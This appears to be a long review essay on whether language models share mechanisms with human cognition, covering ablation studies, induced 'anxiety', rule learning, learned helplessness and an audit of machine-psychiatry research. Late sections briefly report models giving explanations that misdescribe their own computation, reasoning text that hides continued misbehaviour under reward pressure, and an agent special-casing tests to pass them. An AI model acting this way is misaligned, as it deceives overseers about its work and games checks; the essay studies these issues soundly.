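A model can sometimes predict a person's choices without considering the task. Someone who has pressed the same key eight times in a row, for example, will often press it again. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relied on patterns like this. They changed its input in three ways on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. The first removed the task instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial. The second kept only the sequence of keys the person had pressed. The third replaced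 the instructions with a misleading instruction to always answer J.

With no instructions or misleading ones, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. With only the sequence of keys, it did so on two of the four. However, its predictions were significantly better with the original text than in any of these three conditions, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

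The results support only part of this conclusion. The record of a trial often reveals the task. If it shows that a person rejected a leafy tree and would have earned 50 points by planting it, a reader can work out what the game is about without instructions. The misleading instruction is also a poor test, because Centaur was trained to predict what a person would do, and the record showed a person who had been pressing other keys as well as J. Someone asked to predict that person's next choice would be right to ignore the instruction. The condition with only the keys is better evidence of a shortcut, but Centaur beat the psychologists' models on only half of the tasks in that condition.

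Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, made a more detailed test with smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's predictive success remained. The measure starts from the model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. With k options, a model that guesses has a loss of ln k. The proportion retained is

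R = (ln k − loss with reduced text) / (ln k − loss with full text).

With two options, for example, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If the loss is 0.44 with the full text and 0.565 with the reduced text, then R = 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5, so half of the model's advantage over guessing remains. A negative R means the model does worse than guessing.

| What the models received | Average proportion retained |
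|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No task instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and the usual sentence patterns, with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Choices only, with a minimal list of the options | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made little difference, as Liu and Ding had found. Most of the loss, 75.7% of the total between the first row and the last, came when Oh and Gobet masked the content of the stimuli participants saw and the feedback they were given about the results. The paper's abstract calls this 75.7% of the "learned information", but the fall on the retention scale was larger, from 0.84 to −0.12.

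These models evidently needed more than a record of past choices. But the negative values suggest a further problem besides missing information. A well-calibrated model that had only lost useful information would fall back to guessing, whereas these models gave too little probability to what people chose. The placeholders may have disrupted their predictions, since the models had never been trained on similar text. Some of the 75.7% may therefore reflect unfamiliar wording.

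A second test avoids this difficulty because it changes only the order of the trials. In one task, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets were independent, so their order should not matter, and shuffling the earlier ones barely changed the trained models' predictions. In another task, people chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling the earlier trials in this task changed the predictions, as it should. The test used only one task of each kind, but the results fit Oh and Gobet's view that the models adapt their use of information to the task.

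This evidence bears on Centaur only indirectly, because Oh and Gobet ran the masking tests on eight other models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Some of these models predicted the held-out participants as well as their reproduction of Centaur did, but equal accuracy doesn't show that two models use the same information. The models also differed much more on 18 experiments outside the training data, where the larger ones did better. Running the same masking tests on Centaur would be more informative.

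Even if Centaur does use the stimuli and feedback, it might not use them as people do. Oh and Gobet don't claim that their own models do, and they say these models explain nothing about how a choice is generated. They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people's choices are in a familiar kind of experiment, and so how much a theory still has to explain.

### GPT-4's anxiety scores

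GPT-4 can answer a questionnaire much as a person would, although nobody trained it specifically to imitate participants in psychology experiments. In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave it a 20-item clinical questionnaire about how anxious a person feels at the moment. Its score was in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. When the questions followed a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, the score rose to the high-anxiety range. When a relaxation exercise came between the story and the questions, the score was between those two levels, and the researchers attributed the reduction to the exercise.

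The story did not change GPT-4's connection strengths. It was part of the text the model was continuing, so its effect would disappear in a new conversation. That alone does not rule out a temporary state, since a person's anxiety can also pass. But we would also expect these scores from extrapolation, because people have written a lot about how trauma and relaxation affect feelings.

Schulz and Scheuber tested this explanation by having other language models forecast the results. The models were given the stories and relaxation texts and predicted how a healthy adult would score after reading them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B counted as independent, but models from GPT-4's developer did not, because they might share more with it than published text. All three independent models correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, although they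 did not reproduce the score for each text.

All the models gave responses denying knowledge of the study. Such responses are weak evidence, so Schulz and Scheuber's procedure also includes, where possible, at least one forecaster trained before the study appeared. However, if the models had only been repeating published results, one might have expected them to get the separate scores right too.

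Correctly predicting GPT-4's scores does not show that it lacked an anxiety-like state. If a woman has just been in a car accident, her friends could predict that she will score high on an anxiety questionnaire and lower after a relaxation exercise, and she may still be anxious. GPT-4 would probably produce the same scores whether it had a state like hers or had only extrapolated from text, so the experiment gives no good reason to call it anxious.

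The forecasts missed two results. First, GPT-4's score had fallen even after a vacuum-cleaner manual, which Ben-Zion and colleagues used as a neutral text, but this fall did not reappear when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four newer models, including GPT-4o. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell more after the relaxation texts than any forecaster had predicted. Extrapolation, as the forecasters understood it, does not explain the size of this second fall, so it would be a good starting point for studying the model's internals. It is not yet evidence of relief, because the model's later training might have made it respond unusually strongly to calming language.

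In 2026 Wekenborg and colleagues used written scenarios to induce what they called sadness, anxiety and other emotional states in several language models. A mindfulness exercise then lowered the models' ratings of these emotions. But Schulz and Scheuber point out that the exercise also lowered ratings by more than half in models that had not read any of the scenarios. It could not have relieved an induced state in those models, so the drop in the other models' ratings may also have had little to do with relief.

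### Judging the distance between years

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model, which a questionnaire score doesn't show. Li, Yao and colleagues did this for judgements about time in *The Other Mind*. They asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of pairs of years from 0 to 1, using every year from 1525 to 2524, which gave a million ratings for each model.

Larger models tended to treat two years as more similar the further both were from the present. Li and colleagues compared this with the Weber-Fechner law, according to which the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. One extra candle makes an obvious difference in a room with one candle, but hardly any in a room with a hundred. To apply the law to years, they measured each year's distance from 2025 and took the logarithm. For two years i and j before 2025, the predicted difference is

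|ln(2025 − i) − ln(2025 − j)|.

For 2015 and 2005, this is ln 20 − ln 10, or about 0.69. For 1825 and 1815, it is ln 210 − ln 200, or about 0.05. Both pairs are ten years apart, but the recent pair should seem about 14 times as far apart. This formula predicted most models' ratings better than formulas based on the ordinary logarithms of the years or on how many digits differed. When the researchers described the same figures as numbers instead of years, the formula based on ordinary logarithms usually predicted the ratings best.

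Li and colleagues then looked for units that were more active when the input contained the word "Year" than when it contained "Number". These made up 0.7% to 1.7% of the units they examined in each model. In several models, their average activity was lowest for a year near the present and rose towards the past and the future, roughly following the logarithm of the distance. The pattern was clearest in large models. In the best-fitting layer of one model, the logarithm accounted for 76% of the variation in activity for past years.

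The researchers also trained simple programs to recover the different kinds of distance from the activity in each layer. In several models, early layers mainly reflected the size of the number, while distance from the present became easier to recover in later layers. Li and colleagues concluded that the models' processing had converged with human cognition at several levels, which went beyond surface imitation.

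This is better evidence than ratings alone, because it connects the behaviour to activity inside the models. But Li and colleagues only recorded this activity, so they did not show that the ratings depended on it. To find out, someone would have to change the activity of the year-sensitive units and see whether the ratings changed as the theory predicts.

The resemblance to people is also quite general. No people judged the same years in the study, and its comparison relies on the Weber-Fechner law and earlier findings that nerve cells use logarithmic codes. Many systems compress large quantities logarithmically, including the scale on a slide rule, so sharing this feature with the brain does not imply a similar way of judging time.

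Another of the study's findings suggests how the pattern could arise from text. Li and colleagues examined three programs that turn text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The programs also gave similar lists to years in the distant past, and even more similar lists to years in the distant future. Li and colleagues suggest this is because little has been written about specific events in future years. If people write more about recent years than about remote ones, a language model has more information to tell recent years apart.

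People may also find remote years alike because they know less about them. If so, similar information would have produced similar behaviour in people and language models. But people also remember living through some recent years, which no language model does. To separate these influences, a researcher could train models on text that covers some remote century as fully as the present, and test whether the models then distinguish that century's years more easily.

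### Learning hidden rules

A study from Brown University examined behaviour, but the Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* described it as evidence that people and language models reason by remarkably similar mechanisms. David Badre, who heads Brown's department of cognitive and psychological sciences but did not take part in the study, also thought it suggested that they rely on similar computations.

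*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compares how people and language models learn the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". In an earlier experiment, people had seen small sets of shapes, guessed which were wudsy and then learned the right answers. The hidden rule might be "blue or small", or "the only blue object in the set". Loo and colleagues gave several language models written descriptions of the same shapes. Across 112 rules, people labelled 77% of the shapes correctly and Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, labelled 80%.

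The researchers also asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. For simpler rules, which needed only words such as "and", "or" and "not", its later answers were about as accurate as people's. But the rules it stated were often long lists of features, and fewer than half of its final ones were equivalent to the true rule. When the true rule was "the only blue circle in the set", GPT-4 proposed "small blue circle", a different rule that still gave the right label for 98% of the shapes it had seen. People may use approximations like this too, but in the earlier experiment they described their rules too vaguely for the researchers to tell.

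Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a shared method here, so Loo and colleagues compared how learning progressed. They trained Gemma further on people's answers and tested it on new sets of shapes. It accounted for 85% of the variation in people's responses, more than the best existing psychological model, which builds rules from logical parts and estimates how probable each rule is. Gemma's accuracy often dipped at the same points as people's, perhaps because a new example had contradicted the best rule so far. When the researchers instead trained Gemma on the correct answers, it became more accurate but accounted for only 58% of the variation, so its closer match with people was not just a result of learning the rules.

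People learned the rule "same colour as another object", but the trained Gemma stayed near chance on it. Training on 92 of the rules improved Gemma's match with people on the other 20, which used many of the same logical parts. The training made almost no difference to the match on rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, which used parts missing from the training.

Loo and colleagues conclude that the trained model uses computations similar to people's. They note that psychologists drew the same conclusion from the earlier model's success, so it should also apply to a language model that fits better. This is consistent, but it also gives reason to doubt the original conclusion. Loo and colleagues think the two models probably work differently, so they cannot both be right about how people learn the rules. Jake Russin, another Brown researcher, told the Herald that language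 models have an incentive to mimic human thought because they learn to predict human language. This makes it hard to tell whether a match comes from shared principles or imitation.

Even so, the learning curves are stronger evidence than an anxiety score. The original training text probably contained little like these shapes and rules, and a match at each step rules out many methods that would reach the same final accuracy. To find out whether the model forms and rejects rules as people may, researchers would need to look for those rules in its internal activity and change them.

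### Missing what the task does not ask for

People can miss something obvious when they are concentrating on something else. In one experiment, radiologists searched chest scans for small growths called nodules. Experimenters had added a picture of a gorilla to one scan, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it. Many of them had looked straight at it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, reports a similar pattern in language models.

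Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each containing a nodule and an unrelated sign of danger, such as trapped air pressing on a lung. When he asked for all important findings, four models reported the danger almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the danger in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. When he told the models to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the danger.

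The comparison is well designed to show that the instructions caused the omissions, since the same model could report the same danger when asked a broader question. Two other language models judged the answers, with spot checks by Shin, and agreed closely. In a second experiment, Shin added a star or a disc to chest images, and the models again reported fewer of these objects while counting ribs. Those results are less certain because there were only 12 original images, including two duplicates and two that were not X-rays. The main difference remained when Shin excluded the duplicates and the images that were not X-rays.

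The experiments show less about why the models left out the danger. A radiologist who misses the gorilla usually does not know it was there. A model asked about a nodule may have processed the sign of danger but left it out because the request was about something else. A doctor told to report only the nodule might also leave out a danger they had noticed. Shin argues that instructions also cause the human effect, by directing attention, but he thinks the mechanism in language models probably differs from the limit on human attention. He did not examine the models' internal activity, which might show whether the instruction changes how a model processes the danger or only what it writes.

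## What evidence can tell mechanisms apart

Shin's experiments did not settle whether a language model overlooks a sign of danger or notices it but leaves it out of its answer. Psychologists faced a similar problem with learned helplessness, in which an animal exposed to shocks it could not stop later fails to escape shocks even when it can. For decades two theories explained this failure about equally well, and telling them apart required an experiment inside the brain.

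### Two theories of learned helplessness

Martin Seligman and Steven Maier ran the best-known experiment in 1967 with three groups of eight dogs (described in Maier and Seligman, 1976, *Learned Helplessness*). Dogs in the escape group lay in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the yoked group received the same shocks as a partner in the escape group, but only the partner could end them. The third group received no shocks. A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could end a shock by jumping over a barrier. The escape group and the unshocked dogs learned to do this readily, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

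The shocks alone can't explain the difference, because the yoked dogs and their partners received the same ones. Injury is also unlikely, since a helpless dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often jump over the barrier when someone opened a door on the far side at the end of the session.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. An animal has no control over a shock if, for everything it might do,

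P(shock ends | it acts) = P(shock ends | it does not act).

Suppose a shock has a 10% chance of ending in any given second, whether or not the dog presses its panel. The shock will sometimes stop just after a press, but pressing is still useless. Seligman and Maier thought a dog could learn this and would expect the same in the new box, so it would stop trying and be slow to notice when a jump worked.

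The rival theory is that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, and that an animal can learn it has control, which suppresses the passivity. This theory therefore attributes the difference between the two dogs to something protective that the yoked dog's partner learned, rather than to something harmful that the yoked dog learned, as the original theory held.

The 1967 experiment could not separate these theories because it measured only the difference between the groups. The escape group should behave like the unshocked dogs if shocks are harmless to a dog that can end them, and also if shocks push every dog towards passivity but control cancels the effect. Both theories can also explain Seligman and Maier's finding that dogs that had first learned to end shocks were protected against later inescapable ones.

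One finding fit the original theory badly. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, point out that the animals' passivity lasted only two or three days, which is surprisingly short for something learned. But this evidence was not decisive, because a supporter of the theory could reply that the animals forgot what they had learned.

### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

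In *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior* (2005), José Amat and colleagues tested the theories in rats. One group could end tail shocks by turning a wheel, a yoked group received the same shocks but could not control them, and a third group received none. The researchers suspected that when a rat has control, the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain, reduces activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus. This cluster of brainstem cells releases serotonin during stress and contributes to passivity and fear. The researchers temporarily silenced the prefrontal area with the drug muscimol and measured serotonin in the raphe nucleus, as *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* explains.

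The theories make different predictions about rats that have control while this area is inactive. Under the original theory, these rats learn nothing harmful, so they need no protection. Under the rival theory, they lose the protection that control normally gives.

| Experience while the area was silent | Original theory predicts | Rival theory predicts | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks with control | Escape | Passivity | Passivity |
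| Shocks without control | Passivity | Passivity | Passivity |
| No shocks | Escape | Escape | Escape |

The silenced rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as other rats. But a day later they were as passive in a new escape task as rats that had never had control, and their raphe nuclei had responded to the shocks as strongly as those rats' had. Silencing made no difference to the yoked or unshocked rats, so the drug alone did not make rats passive.

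Silencing the area did not keep the yoked rats from learning helplessness. This is strong evidence against one possible defence of the original theory, which is that the silenced rats with a working wheel failed to notice that it worked and so learned that they had no control. To learn that it has no control, a rat has to compare the same two probabilities as it does to learn that it has control. If silencing the area had prevented this comparison, the yoked rats should not have learned helplessness either. The evidence is not conclusive, because another part of the brain might detect a lack of control.

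Amat and colleagues later did the reverse, using a drug to activate the area during inescapable shocks. These rats escaped well afterwards, although they had never had control. Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, accepted that their original theory had things backwards. A 2021 commentary, *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, argues that the evidence does not yet rule out a learned form of helplessness. This caution is fair because an unlearned route to passivity does not exclude a learned one, but the original theory's rival now explains the main result better.

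Nearly all of this research used male rats. Baratta and colleagues report that female rats turn the wheel just as efficiently, but having control does not protect them from later passivity, apparently because they learn the response differently. An animal can learn an action through a goal-directed system, which tracks whether the action causes the outcome, or through a habit system, which links the action to the situation. Wheel-turning mainly engaged the goal-directed system in males and the habit system in females. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, wheel-turning engaged the goal-directed system instead, and control protected them too. The males and females had produced the same behaviour by different mechanisms, which is a clear case of equifinality.

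### Finding where theories disagree

The rat experiment could tell the theories apart because the researchers found a condition in which their predictions differed. Repeating the original experiment with a thousand dogs would not have helped, since the yoked dogs' failure was about equally likely under both theories. Pfungst had used the same method when he tested Clever Hans with questioners who did not know the answer.

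Schulz and Scheuber apply equifinality to compulsive behaviour, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. In a 2011 experiment, Claire Gillan and colleagues taught people responses that earned various outcomes, then told them that some outcomes had become worthless. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses just as well as healthy people did, but they more often kept responding for the worthless outcomes. They might do this because their goal-directed system is weak or because their habits are too strong. Schulz and Scheuber worked out what each theory predicts for an artificial agent that behaves the same way.

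| Test | Weak goal-directed system | Excessively strong habits |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The problem appears after both | The problem appears only after long training |
| Test knowledge of what each response earns | Poor | Good |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The agent keeps responding | The agent stops responding for worthless outcomes |

Some human evidence bears on the first two tests. Gillan's patients knew less about what each response earned, which supports the theory that their goal-directed system is weak. Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people through long training and failed each time. This also counts against the habit theory, though patients may form habits more easily. Nobody has yet run the full set of tests on an agent. The third test would require an agent whose goal-directed and habit pathways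 researchers can silence separately, and few current systems have such separable parts.

### What each kind of evidence can exclude

The best evidence depends on which theories are still in contention.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Error patterns | Methods that would lead to different mistakes | Different methods that fail in the same places |
| Response times | Methods whose steps would take a different amount of time | Different processes that predict the same times |
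| New conditions | Methods that would not work there, if performance stays good | Several methods that would work in both conditions |
| Removal of information | Methods that need the information, if performance stays good | How the system uses what remains |
| Internal recordings | Theories that predict different activity | Whether the behaviour depends on the activity |
| Interventions | Theories in which the altered part has no effect, if behaviour changes | How the part does its work |

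Errors can reveal a method that can't be identified from correct answers. A child who says that 63 − 28 is 45 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If so, she should also say that 71 − 46 is 35, but get 68 − 25 right. If both predictions hold, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The errors don't show whether she never learned to borrow or learned it and forgot, so her teacher would need to ask what she was taught. Response times can help when all the answers are correct, although distinguishing serial from parallel models of memory search required a further experiment that slowed each comparison separately.

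New conditions help to test how general a mechanism is. Maier and Seligman report that dogs shocked in the jumping box were also helpless in the hammock, where they had to press panels with their heads. This makes it less likely that the dogs had just learned a particular movement that got in the way of jumping, as some researchers thought, though a general habit of keeping still could have carried over. The difficulty of the new test also matters. Rats that had received inescapable shocks escaped normally when one lever press was enough, but did badly when they needed three.

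Removing information works in a similar way. Hans could not answer when he couldn't see his questioner, which ruled out arithmetic as the explanation. A failure is harder to interpret if the change also makes the task unfamiliar. The models that Oh and Gobet tested did worse than guessing when some information was masked, perhaps partly because they had not been trained on text like that.

Recordings from inside a system can show that a theory predicts the wrong activity, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the activity causes the behaviour. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, people became more passive after hearing unpleasant sounds they could not control, and recovered when they gained control in a new situation. Those who changed more had stronger activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This fits the experiments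 on rats, but the area might have been responding to people's success rather than helping to produce it.

An intervention can separate these possibilities. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* reports that healthy people's accuracy improved more when they received a weak current above this area during a task that gave them little control. This is better evidence that the area contributes to behaviour when control is low. But current through the scalp also reaches neighbouring areas, and the task involved choices about rewards and losses rather than escape.

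Interventions also need controls, because a change to a brain or network may damage it in general. Amat and colleagues used two good controls, which showed that silencing did not stop rats from learning to turn the wheel and did not affect unshocked rats. Even in an artificial network, where researchers can change any part, confirming that two components are enough for a task may take tens of thousands of trials.

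### Explanations people and models give

People can give sincere but wrong explanations of how they reached an answer, so asking them is not a reliable way to identify the mechanism. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants why they had chosen the face they now held. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had.

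People can sometimes describe accurately how they make decisions. In 2025, Adam Morris and colleagues fitted models to people's choices between options with several features, and found that people's own descriptions of how they chose often matched the models fairly well. A self-report can therefore suggest a hypothesis, but researchers still have to test it against other evidence.

Language models' explanations have the same weakness. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People often explain addition this way, so the model could produce the explanation by extrapolating from training text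 even though it had used another method.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Richardson and colleagues review studies in which this reasoning often did not reflect the computation that produced the answer, sometimes more so in larger models. But if a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the written steps can be part of that computation. One way to check is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may make the text less informative, because the model can learn to stop mentioning misbehaviour while continuing it.

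### From animal models to machines

Researchers who use animals to study mental disorders have standards for deciding when one mechanism can stand in for another. Schulz and Scheuber start from three standards that the psychologist Paul Willner set out in 1984. An animal model has face validity if the animal's behaviour resembles the human condition. It has predictive validity if it responds to the treatments that work in people. It has construct validity if the same theory, supported by the same kind of evidence, explains both the animal's behaviour and the human condition.

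If a passive rat looks depressed and improves with an antidepressant, it has some face and predictive validity as a model of depression. But neither kind of validity shows whether the rat has learned to expect failure or has only failed to suppress an unlearned reaction. That is a question of construct validity, which concerns what process, if any, the rat shares with a depressed person.

Face validity is even weaker evidence in a language model, because the model can imitate descriptions of depressed people. Predictive validity is also weak, since drugs have no counterpart in a machine and a calming exercise presented as text may simply prompt a calmer answer. Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose three criteria for claiming that a state in a machine corresponds to a process in people.

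The cause criterion requires evidence that something changed in the machine and that the machine's history caused the change. Researchers can copy a trained model exactly, expose only one copy to the experience, and compare the two over repeated runs. This is a better comparison than psychologists can make with people. Researchers should also test the exposed copy in a new conversation to see whether the change lasts.

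To meet the alternatives criterion, researchers have to rule out explanations that involve no shared process, such as a bias in the questionnaire, general damage to the model or extrapolation from training text. If a text induces the state, they can ask other models to forecast the text's effect, as Schulz and Scheuber did with GPT-4's anxiety scores. If further training induces it, they can describe that training to a copy of the model that has not had it. If reading the description changes the copy in the same way, the result does not show that the model needed the training itself.

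The correspondence criterion requires a named theory of the human process and at least one rival theory that predicts a different result for some intervention. The machine's behaviour must match the theory and not the rival, and a match does not count if forecasters predicted it from text. Schulz and Scheuber accept that this last rule may discard some true matches, because they want to avoid false claims.

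### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced a comparable state in them.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Most studies soundly compared the machine with an unchanged copy, so there was usually good reason to think that the experience had changed its responses. But no study of a machine trained on text ran a test that ruled out extrapolation. In nine cases, extrapolation could not explain the change, either because the agent had never trained on text or because every condition used the same input. In 13 studies, the data supported an explanation without a human-like process. One of the 43 studies described chatbots that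 bet on a losing slot machine as addicted. Half the versions of its instructions mentioned possible hidden patterns, and the reasoning that the researchers attributed to an illusion of control was most prominent with those versions.

Only three studies compared a named theory with its rivals, and none was conclusive. One examined two explanations of disorganised speech in psychosis, but neither alone matched the results. Another compared explanations of depression, but its researchers counted symptoms afterwards instead of working out in advance what each theory predicted.

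The third was Schulz's earlier study, modelled on learned helplessness, which used 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If control had made no difference, the chance of this would have been 1 in 65,536, so the result is strong evidence that control affected later learning. Nothing in the input described helplessness, but the study left extrapolation untested because Schulz did not check whether a copy that had only read about the training would change in the same way.

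Two language models from different developers rated the studies in the audit, and no person checked the ratings. The models agreed on the overall classification of 41 of the 43 studies but agreed less about the alternatives criterion. Schulz and Scheuber wrote the criteria and included Schulz's study. Their main finding is easier to trust than the exact counts, since a reader can check whether a study ran a test for extrapolation. The finding shows that the studies had not established that the machines had the processes attributed to them, not that the machines lacked those processes.

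### Judging AI agents by what they do along the way

An AI agent acts in steps, such as searching websites or editing files, so researchers can examine how it reaches a result as well as the result itself. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should examine both. They illustrate equifinality with two negotiators who get the same discount, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. A score that records only the discount would not distinguish them.

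They express the problem formally. Let M be the score and φ the property of interest, such as the strategy an agent uses. If two agents, A and B, have

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B),

then the score does not identify the property. A further test is useful if it gives different results whenever φ differs. For example, two programming agents may both fix a bug well enough to pass 20 tests. One has written special code for the cases in the tests, while the other has corrected the underlying fault. New cases, or a look at their edits, would distinguish them.

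Such differences also arise in robot controllers. Cherep and colleagues describe a 2021 study of controllers that could only switch each motor fully on or off. These controllers scored as well as ordinary ones in standard simulations, but their abrupt movements could damage a real robot. A 2023 study compared learned walking controllers with simple oscillators that ignored the robot's sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual tests, but when the sensors were noisy, the learned controllers did much worse while the oscillators kept working.

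Richardson and colleagues propose "process audits" for both people and machines. In one test, someone receives a problem with too little information to determine a single answer, and the auditor scores whether they notice. In other tests, the auditor introduces new information halfway through, disputes an answer, or returns to a problem in a later session after removing the notes from the earlier one. Richardson and colleagues cite a study by Milena Rmus and colleagues in which measures of this kind could distinguish people from AI agents even on some tasks where both performed equally well.

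These proposals would reveal more than a final score, but a sequence of actions is still behaviour, so it can narrow down the possible mechanisms without establishing which one produced it.

*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes inferring the source of a behaviour from what changes it. Researchers would vary an agent's instructions, role, goals and surroundings. A behaviour that persists probably comes from what the agent has learned or how it is built, while one that changes more likely comes from the conditions the researchers varied.

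This rule is a sensible first step, but it can mislead. Zhang and colleagues include training with human feedback, along with roles and rules, among the influences on how an agent expresses its abilities. But this training changes the model's connection strengths, so its effects can persist however the instructions change. A researcher following their rule would then look for the source in the wrong place. Comparing the model before and after the training would be a more direct test.

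### When the output is enough

Cherep and colleagues accept that a score is a good measure when it captures the property people care about. Schulz and Scheuber make a similar point about testing psychological treatments on language models. Even if a model has no state like anxiety, its answers may predict how patients will respond, and researchers can check those predictions against trials with people.

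Checks of this kind support predictions only for similar people and treatments. If a model correctly predicts the results of 20 trials of relaxation exercises, that is a good reason to use it to predict the results of a slightly different exercise, but a much weaker reason to trust its predictions about a treatment that nobody has written about.

Knowing the mechanism also helps us judge whether conditions have changed in a way that matters. Sensor noise is a serious change for a walking robot whose controller relies on sensors, but it makes no difference to one driven by an oscillator that doesn't use them. Someone who had seen only the robots' equal scores could not tell which one the noise would affect.
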